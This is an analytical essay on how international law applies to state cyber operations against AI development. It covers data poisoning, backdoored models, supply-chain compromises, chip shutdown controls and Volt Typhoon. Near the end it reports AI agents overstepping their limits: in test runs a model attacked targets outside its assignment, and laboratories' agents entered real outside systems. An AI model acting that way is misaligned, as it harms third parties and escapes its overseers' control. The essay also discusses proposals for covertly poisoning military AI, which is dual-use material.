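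*In Defense of Sovereignty in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0*, by a member of the Tallinn Manual's expert group, describes the opposing case before answering it. Those who deny that sovereignty is itself a rule tend to point to Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which mentions a state's territorial integrity but prohibits only the threat or use of force against it. They see sovereignty as a background principle that influences other rules.

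The best precedent on the other side is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which the African Union cites. The International Court of Justice ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, and it treated the violation as unlawful in itself. But the case involved warships, so a British lawyer could reply that it doesn't settle whether the same rule applies when only data crosses the border.

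France, the Netherlands and the African Union all treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break, but they set different thresholds. The African Union adopted the strictest position in January 2024, treating any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another state as unlawful, however little harm results. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of its systems may be a breach. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls this view "pure" sovereignty and also counts Iran and Switzerland among its supporters.

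The Netherlands said in 2019 that respect for sovereignty is an obligation in its own right, but it broadly follows the Tallinn experts, who don't treat access alone as a violation. They look for physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with a function that belongs to government. Kurosaki puts Japan and most Western governments in this group.

The American position is harder to classify. Opinio Juris lists the US among the states that require some harm, while Kurosaki says it has avoided committing to a sovereignty rule at all. Kurosaki's description fits the record better. In 2020 the Defense Department's general counsel said there was too little consistent state practice to conclude that the law generally forbids cyber operations on another state's territory without that state's consent. In 2021 the US said only that such operations could be unlawful "in certain circumstances".

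These positions tend to follow each government's interests. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, a 2017 reply to Corn and Taylor, points out that a clearer rule might force the Defense Department to show more restraint or risk accusations of illegality. In *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, Lahmann (2022) calls the outlook of the US and its Five Eyes intelligence partners "cyber imperialism" and the rival outlook of China, Russia and Iran "cyber-Westphalia", after the treaties often associated with the modern idea of sovereignty.

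States with few hackers have more reason to want a strict rule. The African Union warns that a harm threshold would in practice serve the most powerful states. Garcia (2026), a student note on state cyber operations, argues that cyberattacks disproportionately affect developing states and their sovereignty.

Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the African Union's position, and cites Terry (2024), whose *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* presents that position as a rejection of the Tallinn approach. The African Union has 55 members, so a large number of states took this side at once. But states can't create customary law by majority vote. It develops when they generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. The strict rule would also outlaw most remote espionage, which many governments practise, so it is too early to call it law.

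Corn and Jensen's conclusion is therefore strongest under the British view of sovereignty and weaker under stricter ones. Under the African Union's rule, the US would need some further legal justification just to enter a Chinese server.

### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

International law recognises two excuses that might apply. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out their conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

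A state can take countermeasures only after another state has acted unlawfully towards it. It should normally call on the other state to stop first, although Britain does not accept that notice is always required before a covert cyber operation. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Schmitt's *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations* presents them as an option for victims of operations too mild to justify self-defence.

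China's AI programme breaks no rule, so there is no unlawful act for the US to counter. The US might point to something else, such as the theft of American models, but it would have to show that the Chinese state, and not just a Chinese company, was responsible. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, expects AI to make this harder to prove, since it can be used to forge the traces that investigators rely on and to hide a state's use of proxies.

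The US would also have to say which rule the theft had broken. If sovereignty isn't a rule, copying a model without coercing anyone probably doesn't break one. The US would have a legal complaint under the strict view of sovereignty, but it would then have to accept that the kind of intrusion its own agencies want to be free to carry out is illegal too.

Poisoning also fits badly with the reversibility requirement. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoned data can be extremely difficult or impossible to remove from a model. A saboteur who kept a list of the altered records could help the victim clean the dataset, but any model already trained on it would still need repair.

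A state can plead necessity even if no other state has wronged it first. The plea lets it break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if doing so does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A state can't use the plea if it helped to cause the danger.

Someone who fears superintelligence might argue that the danger is grave enough to justify sabotage. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, that a distant danger can count as imminent, but only if it is certain and inevitable. Nobody can show that a Chinese model still in training poses such a danger. The US has other ways to protect itself, such as restricting chip exports, improving its own security and negotiating. China could also argue that the US helped create the danger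 by racing.

The African Union has reserved its position on whether countermeasures are lawful and on the limits of necessity. Its members may therefore agree that an intrusion is unlawful without agreeing on what the victim is allowed to do in response.

### Three ways to corrupt a dataset

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 01* examines election interference by testing a series of incidents against the rules on sovereignty and intervention. The same method works for data poisoning. In each case below, an American agency acts in peacetime, makes no demand and causes no physical damage.

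| Rule | False material on the public web | Altered data on a laboratory's servers | Altered data behind a public health service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty, any unauthorised access | Probably no breach | Breach | Breach |
| Sovereignty, harm required | Probably no breach | Disputed | Breach if it disrupts the service |
| Intervention, narrow coercion | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely if it prevents care |
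| Intervention, broad coercion | Unlikely unless the effects are very large | Arguable | Likely if it restricts essential care |

Placing false material on the public web is the easiest of the three to defend. The agency publishes pages on its own websites, and a Chinese laboratory chooses to collect them. Since nobody has entered a Chinese computer, even the African Union's ban on unauthorised access would probably not apply. This could change if the agency hacked somebody else's website to plant the material, because it would have entered infrastructure in the country hosting that website.

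The agency might still struggle to keep the effects lawful. White notes that civilian and military systems share and reuse datasets, so poisoned data may spread far beyond the laboratory meant to collect it. If false medical pages ended up in a hospital's chatbot, the operation would begin to resemble the third case. The experiments also suggest that poisoned web pages are a poor way to degrade a whole model, so the method easiest to defend legally may do little to slow China.

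The dispute over sovereignty matters most when the agency enters the laboratory's servers. The African Union would consider the entry unlawful even before the agency altered any files. The British government would look for coercion, which would be hard to find if one private company had lost only a few months' work. The Tallinn experts' criteria give no clear answer. The machines still run and a private laboratory isn't performing a government function, so a violation would depend on whether there had been a loss of functionality.

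Kurosaki explains why this is hard to apply to poisoning. A model with a backdoor is arguably impaired from the moment somebody poisons it, but the developer may have no evidence of this until the backdoor activates, perhaps years later. A rule that requires harm therefore gives the victim little protection at the time of the intrusion. If the poisoning instead made a model so obviously unreliable that its owner had to withdraw it, the owner would have a better argument that it had stopped functioning.

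The third case is the hardest to defend. Suppose the agency enters a provincial health service's computers and alters the records behind an AI system that sorts emergency patients. The Tallinn experts say that altering data so as to interfere with social services can violate sovereignty. Braverman's examples of prohibited intervention include disabling hospital computers and disrupting ambulance dispatch systems. This case is close even to her illustration of the narrow reading, an operation that prevents a state from paying for essential services. If patients died as a result, the operation might also amount to a use of force.

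Hospitals would have little reason to use the system, and the agency would have little reason to attack it, unless people relied on its output. That reliance would probably weaken any argument by the agency that it had changed only a few records and that doctors could overrule the system.

Corn and Jensen's conclusion is persuasive in the first case, depends on an unresolved dispute in the second and offers little help in the third. This fits their advice to judge each operation separately, but their phrase "carefully crafted" leaves a lot to the saboteur's judgement. An agency has much less control over who later trains on the data than over which server it enters.

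### China as the saboteur

Now suppose that a Chinese intelligence agency breaks into an American laboratory's servers and alters the training data for the laboratory's next model. The agency makes no demands. The laboratory discovers the change eight months later, after customers have started using the model, and has to withdraw it.

China's lawyers could defend the operation with Corn and Jensen's reasoning. They could argue that the data belonged to a private company, the chips still work and the US government has changed none of its policies. The US would find this hard to answer without a sovereignty rule. Kurosaki makes a similar point about an intrusion into AI projects that the US shares with its allies. The US would have no clear basis for calling the intrusion unlawful, and so none for taking countermeasures. It could still respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts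 such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions.

Kurosaki finds this hard to reconcile with recent American policy. In 2025 the Biden administration cited national security when it created export controls on the weights of advanced models, though the US government rescinded the rule that May. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative whose 24 signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". A June 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to prioritize defending AI systems from cyberattack. Kurosaki reads these measures as implicit claims that stealing or poisoning American AI is wrongful. But the US may only want to protect something valuable, as governments do when they guard secrets from lawful espionage.

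The permissive reading leaves the US with more options than Kurosaki's argument suggests. If China may lawfully alter an American dataset, the US may lawfully alter a Chinese one in return, without having to justify it as a countermeasure. But the US loses the right to claim compensation or to suspend a treaty obligation to China in response. It would also have trouble persuading France to help with a cyber operation that the French government considers unlawful.

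Even so, a rule that lets both sides corrupt each other's data is worse for the side with more to lose. At present that is the US, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity and the leading models. Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* calls the US particularly vulnerable because its military and defence-related projects rely on open-source, commercial or foreign data. The permissive reading made more sense when American agencies could expect to do far more damage than the US would suffer.

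One objection to a strict rule is that China will sabotage American laboratories whatever the law says, so the rule would restrain only the US. China has presented itself as a champion of "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, yet Western governments regard it as one of the most active intruders into foreign networks. This is a fair reason not to rely on the law for protection, but a weaker one for declaring such intrusions lawful, because the US could then no longer call them unlawful when it caught China carrying them out.

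A government could instead draw the line between copying data and altering it. Spies could still read files on a foreign server, but changing them without permission would violate sovereignty. Under this rule, the US would have a legal complaint against the Chinese agency in this example without outlawing its own espionage. But it would also have to stop altering data on foreign servers without consent.

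### What states have done, and what their silence proves

The US has already altered data abroad. In Operation Glowing Symphony, begun in 2016, American military hackers attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda, some of which was on servers in countries outside the fighting. *It's the Principle* (2021) says the planned operations involved deleting and manipulating data. If sovereignty is a rule of international law, the US risked breaking it by acting without the consent of the countries where the servers were. The article treats this as a reason to reject the rule, because states sometimes need to act immediately.

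The operation suggests that the US did not think it always had to ask for consent. But the target was an armed group that many governments were fighting. A country that tolerated the deletion of Islamic State videos from a commercial server has not thereby accepted that a rival may corrupt its AI industry's data.

No government has publicly admitted to poisoning a rival's training data or accused another of breaking international law by doing so. That silence could mean that states accept such operations, that they don't know about them or that none has happened. The International Law Commission said in 2018 that a failure to react can count as evidence of a customary rule only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A government that hasn't discovered the poisoning can't react to it, so its silence would not count.

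Victims may also have their own reasons for not calling an operation illegal. When President Obama responded in December 2016 to Russia's hacking of the Democratic National Committee, he did not call it a violation of international law. In the Texas Law Review, Jens David Ohlin suggests that the US may have wanted to remain free to conduct similar operations itself. A government that stays silent for this reason does not necessarily believe that the other side acted lawfully.

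Corn and Jensen note that no state has claimed that Stuxnet was a use of force. Iran's silence is slightly better evidence for the permissive side, because Iran knew about the damage and had good reason to complain. But it may have preferred not to draw attention to its weakness or commit itself to a military response. Neither the US nor Israel has claimed a right to do what Stuxnet did, so the case does not establish such a right.

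Denials can even support the stricter rules. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by citing the rule's exceptions confirms the rule. Kurosaki applies this reasoning to cyber operations. China denied breaking into the US Office of Personnel Management, from which hackers took the records of more than 21 million people in 2015, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion. Neither claimed that such conduct was lawful, so he concludes that both left the sovereignty rule intact.

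His argument assumes that there was already a rule for them to break, which Britain disputes. A spy agency will deny an operation to protect its methods and avoid embarrassment, whether or not it thinks the operation was lawful. The published positions of France, Britain and the African Union are better evidence than these denials, because each had to say what it believed the law to be. None of them deals specifically with corrupting AI training data, so anyone who applies them to it has to argue by analogy.

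## Access planted in advance in software, chips and power grids

Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime to disrupt it later. Until the intruder acts, the system works normally and the intrusion looks like espionage. The intruder may never act. This makes pre-positioning hard to classify, both for the engineers who find it and for lawyers. The known cases involve software suppliers and power companies, while for chips there is so far only an accusation.

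### One supplier, many targets

A supplier's customers have agreed to install whatever it sends them. When a company updates a program, it usually checks that the update came from the supplier, but not what the update contains. If an intruder alters the update before the supplier sends it out, the altered version will pass that check at every customer. A chip maker is in a similar position, because the software built into its chips runs beneath anything the customer can easily inspect. A contractor who maintains the control systems of a dozen power companies is also in a similar position.

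AI developers rely on many small suppliers. One open-source package, LiteLLM, passes requests to models from different companies and has about 95 million downloads a month, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems*. It has far fewer users than that, since one company may download a package thousands of times, but it often holds the passwords and keys to their cloud accounts. In March 2026, hackers put malicious code into the version that developers install and left the public source code clean, so reading the source would not have revealed the attack.

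Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that researchers blamed the LiteLLM compromise on TeamPCP, a hacking group behind several similar attacks, not on a state. A victim would have struggled at first to tell whether the attacker was a criminal or an intelligence agency, because both would begin by stealing access keys.

Going through a supplier has a drawback for a saboteur. Every extra customer who receives the malicious code is another who might notice it.

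### SolarWinds and Mastra

In 2020, hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps IT departments manage their networks. They added a backdoor to Orion's updates and began sending out the altered versions in the spring. About 18,000 customers installed one. The White House later said that the hackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6% of the customers they could have chosen. Nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye found that it was a victim.

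Investigators have established how the backdoor spread and that the hackers used it to steal emails and files. In April 2021, the US and British governments attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Russia denied responsibility. There is no public evidence that the hackers damaged anything. They probably could have, because software that manages a network can often reconfigure it. At an AI developer, similar access might have let them shut down machines during a training run or reach saved copies of the model.

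A North Korean group has since compromised Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents. On 17 June 2026, the hackers published 141 malicious Mastra packages within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*. Microsoft (2026) found that they had taken over the account of one maintainer who could publish across the whole project. The malicious code ran as soon as a developer installed a package, even if they never used it.

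Microsoft noticed the attack because someone had published this Mastra release by hand, with no matching change in the source code, whereas earlier releases had come from an automated system. It attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that it also blames for compromising Axios, a popular programming package, in April.

Sapphire Sleet mainly wanted money, and its software looked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The software also let the hackers run further commands on infected computers, and on some they installed a second, more durable means of access. A saboteur could have used the same access to steal a developer's credentials and alter the developer's products. Microsoft describes theft and continuing access, but no altered models or training data.

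Companies use Mastra to build products on finished models, so an attacker who controlled it could disrupt the use of AI more easily than its development. To reach a training run, a saboteur would need to compromise a package that the training code relies on, or the computer of someone who works on that code.

Model repositories offer the same kind of reach, though the intruders at Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's agents and not a state's.

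### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged "backdoor security risks". According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking technology. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

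Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, went further and said that hardware backdoors could allow a remote shutdown of the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any backdoor, as the Vietnamese magazine Điện tử và Ứng dụng reported in *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. The public evidence supports only a suspicion, because the regulator's statement did not describe a hidden control found in any chip. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the matter either, since it is hard to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no such control.

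The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require chip makers to verify where their advanced chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply to a server in Singapore from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shenzhen.

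In March 2026, the American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, which appears in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). On 30 November, the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the US to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

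The Senate put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering it on 3 December. One advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

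Infobae points out that the bill would reveal where a diverted chip had gone but would not let the US switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating. That would come close to the control that China alleged, except that buyers would know about it.

A working shutdown control would be a powerful weapon against AI development because it could stop thousands of chips in the middle of a training run. The developer would still have saved copies of the model, but no machines on which to resume training. Chinese developers could reduce the risk by keeping their chips off the internet and delaying software updates. The control would also endanger the US if American data centres used the same chips. Anyone who stole the means of switching them off could do more harm there than in China, because the US has far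 more computing power.

Suspicion alone may already have reduced China's computing power. In January 2026, Chinese authorities restricted imports of the H200, a better Nvidia chip that Washington had cleared for sale. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) says that Chinese companies had ordered about two million H200s for the year, worth more than $54 billion. By August, Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero. Security was only one possible motive. China also wanted to help its own chip makers and may have wanted leverage in trade talks.

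The US has similar fears about Chinese equipment. According to *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made power grid equipment in August 2026, allowing the government to block purchases and have risky components isolated or replaced.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the American name for a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who have entered the networks of power, water, transport and communications companies in the US. In February 2024, three US agencies, including CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers, concluded that the group was preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict with the US (CISA, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). The hackers had kept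 their access to some networks for at least five years, according to the copy of the advisory published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024).

The intrusions are well established. For example, the hackers were in the control-system network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, from February to November 2023. Their purpose is less certain, but it is reasonable to infer that they were preparing for sabotage. Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory* gives the agencies' main argument, which is that the hackers' targets and behaviour don't fit ordinary espionage. Access to a water company yields little useful intelligence but could let an attacker cut off the water. The Chinese government denies involvement and has accused the US of inventing the story.

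American officials have sometimes suggested that the danger has passed. Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency said in July 2025 that the Volt Typhoon hackers had wanted to stay in American networks for a long time but had "really failed". She said the government had found the hackers, learned their methods and taught companies to detect them, according to TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure*.

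Later evidence suggests they adapted. Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, reported in February 2026 that a group closely linked to Volt Typhoon had continued to break into American electricity, oil and gas companies during 2025. Its chief executive, Robert Lee, said the group had reached the systems that control industrial processes and had taken only information useful for disruption, nothing valuable as intellectual property (SoylentNews reposted the story). Dragos has a commercial interest in the threat, but Lee's claim about what the group took is specific.

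In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, described how the Volt Typhoon hackers now hide. They send their traffic through a chain of hijacked devices, such as home routers, and build a new chain each time. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026), there may be six devices between the hacker and the victim, and the last is in the US, so the traffic looks domestic. The hackers have also targeted network-management software, the same kind of product as SolarWinds' Orion, because it saves them from working through a network one machine at a time.

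Lumen's monitoring has led to hundreds of warnings to victims over three years. Lead researcher Michael Horka cautioned that this does not capture all of the group's activity, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). The victims also include universities, defence contractors and government bodies, so the figure does not show how many power companies were warned.

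A state might want access in so many places because defenders could find any one foothold. Suppose defenders have a 20% chance each year of finding a given foothold. The chance that it survives five years is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a state would need six footholds for a 90% chance of having at least one left. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that defenders find each foothold independently. In practice, finding one often exposes others, as Walter's account implies.

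Officials cited in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) say hackers could cut off power or access to ports to cause panic or delay an American military response. The hackers targeted Hawaii, California and Texas more than other US states, which fits preparation for a conflict over Taiwan. California and Texas also have many AI companies and data centres, but Black Lotus Labs attributes the pattern to the states' military bases and communications links.

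A blackout would probably not delay an AI project for long. When Russian hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, it was restored within hours. Large data centres have batteries and generators, and a developer could resume from saved copies of its work, so a three-day outage would set it back little more than three days. To cause a delay of months, hackers would have to damage equipment that is hard to replace, such as large transformers, which are made to order and can take years to arrive. In a 2007 test, the US government destroyed a diesel generator using only commands sent to its controls, but damaging many sites at once would be far harder.

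In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, says that expanding the grid for the AI race gives adversaries more targets. He thinks hackers are probably already inside some infrastructure networks, waiting. He worries most about military bases that depend on small rural utilities, where one person may handle all the IT.

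### When a dormant implant breaks the law

The Volt Typhoon hackers could describe their intrusions as spying, which no treaty bans as such. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that remote cyber operations involving devices in another country were not unlawful in themselves, especially if they had little or no effect there (Visek, 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). Such access would be unlawful in itself only under the strict view of sovereignty.

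But calling an operation espionage does not make it lawful. CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a teaching case from a NATO-affiliated research centre, describes a state that steals vaccine research and disrupts a hospital's computers. The analysis applies the same rules on sovereignty, intervention and force to both acts. A victim can complain about a blackout that spies cause by accident, but has much weaker grounds to complain about a dormant implant because it has not caused anything yet.

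The victim could argue that the implant is an unlawful threat of force. The 2024 article *Cyber-rattling* examines this question.

An implant that could open a dam or wreck a power station's turbines could support this argument, because using it that way would be an unlawful use of force. An implant that could only interrupt a company's computing for an afternoon probably couldn't support it. Many implants only provide access, and what an intruder could do with that access depends on tools he hasn't installed yet.

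A threat also has to be communicated. The Tallinn experts do not count an action as a threat if it endangers another state but conveys no message to it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice was not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's border were an unlawful threat, although they were held openly. An implant that its owner hopes nobody will find is an even weaker example of a threat. The victim will feel threatened if it discovers the implant, but that does not mean the intruder has communicated a threat.

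The answer changes if the intruder uses the implant to warn a rival. If a government said, "Stop this AI project or the lights will go out," and pointed to access it already had, that would be a clear threat of force, provided the resulting blackout would amount to force. A hint is harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting in Geneva, had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a warning. The remarks were reportedly indirect, and China continued to deny responsibility in public. They were probably too vague to count as a threat of force, though they came closer to one than planting access and saying nothing.

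Researchers at the European think tank interface describe Volt Typhoon as more aggressive than the political espionage that states largely accept, but below the threshold of armed conflict. They add that states may be unwilling or legally unable to respond with coercive countermeasures. The victim can still remove the implant, warn others and, if it catches the hackers, prosecute them.

### The UN norms

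Governments have tried to fill this legal gap with promises. In 2015, a group of experts from 20 countries, including the US, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them.

Under one norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the products they buy, and should try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". A government that ordered a chip maker to hide a shutdown control in the H20 would plainly violate this norm. The SolarWinds backdoor is also hard to reconcile with it. A location check required by a published law is different because it isn't hidden, and Foster's licence check wouldn't be hidden either. China could still object to depending on chips that another government can disable, but it would have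 been warned before buying them.

Another norm covers critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. A state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its operation, if this is "contrary to its obligations under international law". This condition weakens the norm, which seems to forbid only what another rule already forbids. Volt Typhoon also hasn't cut off anyone's power, and on a literal reading the norm doesn't prohibit a state from preparing to do so, even for five years.

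The norm might not protect AI, because each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. Almost any state would count a power company, but it might not count a private laboratory's data centre unless hospitals or government offices had come to depend on it.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* involves both norms. A state's intelligence services compromise a supplier of industrial control systems, use that access to get into another country's power grid, and later cause prolonged blackouts. The analysis examines whether the blackouts are a use of force, a prohibited intervention or a violation of sovereignty, and whether states have a separate duty to leave other countries' critical infrastructure alone. The victim has several possible legal claims once the power goes out, but it may have to rely on the voluntary norms while the intruders are only inside the supplier.

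Wydra (2025) argues for a binding treaty, based on the norms, that would define force and armed attack in cyberspace so that states could lawfully respond in self-defence. A treaty would make it easier to say what counts as a violation. But compliance would be difficult to verify, since inspectors cannot search every network for dormant implants. The treaty would also require the states with the best access to give it up.

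### When private hackers act for a state

An intrusion by intelligence officers is legally the act of their state, even if they exceed their orders. Governments often use private companies instead. In August 2026, US authorities seized internet domains used by a group called QTFY, which had been breaking into American networks since at least 2018. Its targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve and, in September 2024, three Department of Energy national laboratories. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that the group worked from a private front company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. The Justice Department says the company's clients included China's military and its Ministry of State Security, according to The New Republic's *Trump Silent as Chinese Hackers Target Tons of Government Websites*.

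Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in the Nicaragua case. The US had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but the court held that the US would have been responsible for their abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations involved. In 1999, an international criminal tribunal proposed a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice kept its own test in 2007.

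A state is therefore not responsible for a company's hacking just because it is a client. If the Ministry of State Security told the company to break into a particular laboratory, China is responsible for that intrusion. If the ministry only bought a scanning tool, and the company used the same tool to break into a hospital for its own profit, China probably isn't responsible for the hospital intrusion. An American prosecutor can charge the hackers in both cases, but to hold China responsible under international law, the US would need evidence about each operation, which may be held in Nanjing.

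*Cyberattacks, Modern Sovereignty Violations, and the Disadvantage to Developing States*, a student law note, argues for relaxing these tests. That would make it harder for governments to avoid responsibility by using contractors, but it would also make mistakes more likely, and AI hackers have given states more opportunities to make them.

### Intrusions by AI

AI systems now carry out much of the work of an intrusion. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with people stepping in only for a few decisions. According to The Blaze, Google has since reported that a China-linked group ran AI tools inside its victims' networks, which let it use the victims' computing power and produce less suspicious traffic.

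Some models attack targets without being asked. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The Next Web reported the figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The test doesn't show how often the model would do this with its safeguards on.

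During tests in 2026, AI laboratories' own agents entered other organisations' real systems several times, including in the Hugging Face intrusion.

An accident of this kind could easily look like a state attack. Suppose that during a test, an American laboratory's agents break into a Chinese company that hosts AI models. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American computers, many operations running at once and a search for files connected with AI. All of this fits an intelligence agency trying to steal or corrupt a rival's models. The investigators would not know that the agents were trying to pass a test.

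The traffic's apparent origin would not help the investigators much, because state hackers hide behind other people's machines and an American address doesn't prove that Americans were responsible. The investigators could also mistake a genuine American laboratory for a front, since China's own agencies allegedly use one. The laboratory itself might not yet know what its AI agents had done, just as OpenAI didn't know for several days in July.

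The intrusion would not be an American act under the effective-control test, because a private company's agents caused it without government instructions. The US could still be responsible for failing to stop it if officials knew the agents were attacking Chinese systems and let them continue. An innocent explanation would be harder to believe if the laboratory also had a Pentagon contract, though the contract alone would not make every test a government operation.

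China could itself break international law if it responded mistakenly. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the US claimed that it had acted in self-defence against attacks by Iran. The International Court of Justice required the US to prove that Iran had carried out the attacks, and found the evidence insufficient. The International Law Commission similarly holds that a state that takes countermeasures against a wrong that did not happen may be responsible for its own unlawful conduct, even if it acted in good faith.

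The laboratory would have better evidence than most suspects, because it normally logs its agents' commands. The US could pass on the relevant parts through the new incident channel with China. But those logs might also reveal how the model finds software weaknesses, including some that nobody has fixed yet. American officials would have to decide how much to show a rival in order to be believed.

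## Poisoning an enemy's military AI before a war, and the law once the war begins

In peacetime, a state that expects a war could poison the data used to build an enemy's military AI, but it would gain nothing until the fighting starts. The law of armed conflict does not apply when the saboteur acts, but it does when the poisoned system is used in battle. Lawyers disagree about how to deal with that delay and about whether corrupting a model counts as an attack.

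### Conti's proposal

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposed in Articles of War in June 2025 that the United States covertly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. In one of his examples, a drone trained to recognise military vehicles might fail to recognise American ones because the US had corrupted its training data. Conti also expects an indirect benefit, because an army that stopped trusting its targeting software would go back to slower human judgement. He thinks poisoning takes few resources, while looking for it takes many.

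He warns planners against saying that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification", and prefers to say that it may make mistakes more likely, especially when combined with camouflage and decoys.

The saboteur would first have to reach the data. Conti thinks an engineer working secretly for the US inside the enemy's programme would have the best chance, though this is the hardest and riskiest method. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) describes easier ways in, through the public datasets, borrowed models and hired labellers that civilian developers also use. Military developers may need these sources because pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarce. Even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones.

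Over 90% of the Chinese students who come to the US for a doctorate in AI stay afterwards, which Conti also sees as an opportunity. But people who stay are more likely to work in American laboratories than in Chinese ones, so the figure is better evidence of a vulnerability for the US than of an opportunity.

Conti relies on Title 50 of the US Code for domestic authority. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government openly acknowledging its role. The president must approve a covert action in a document called a finding, and the government must notify Congress. An intelligence agency would lead the operation, with technical help from the Defense Department. Conti cites the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as precedent.

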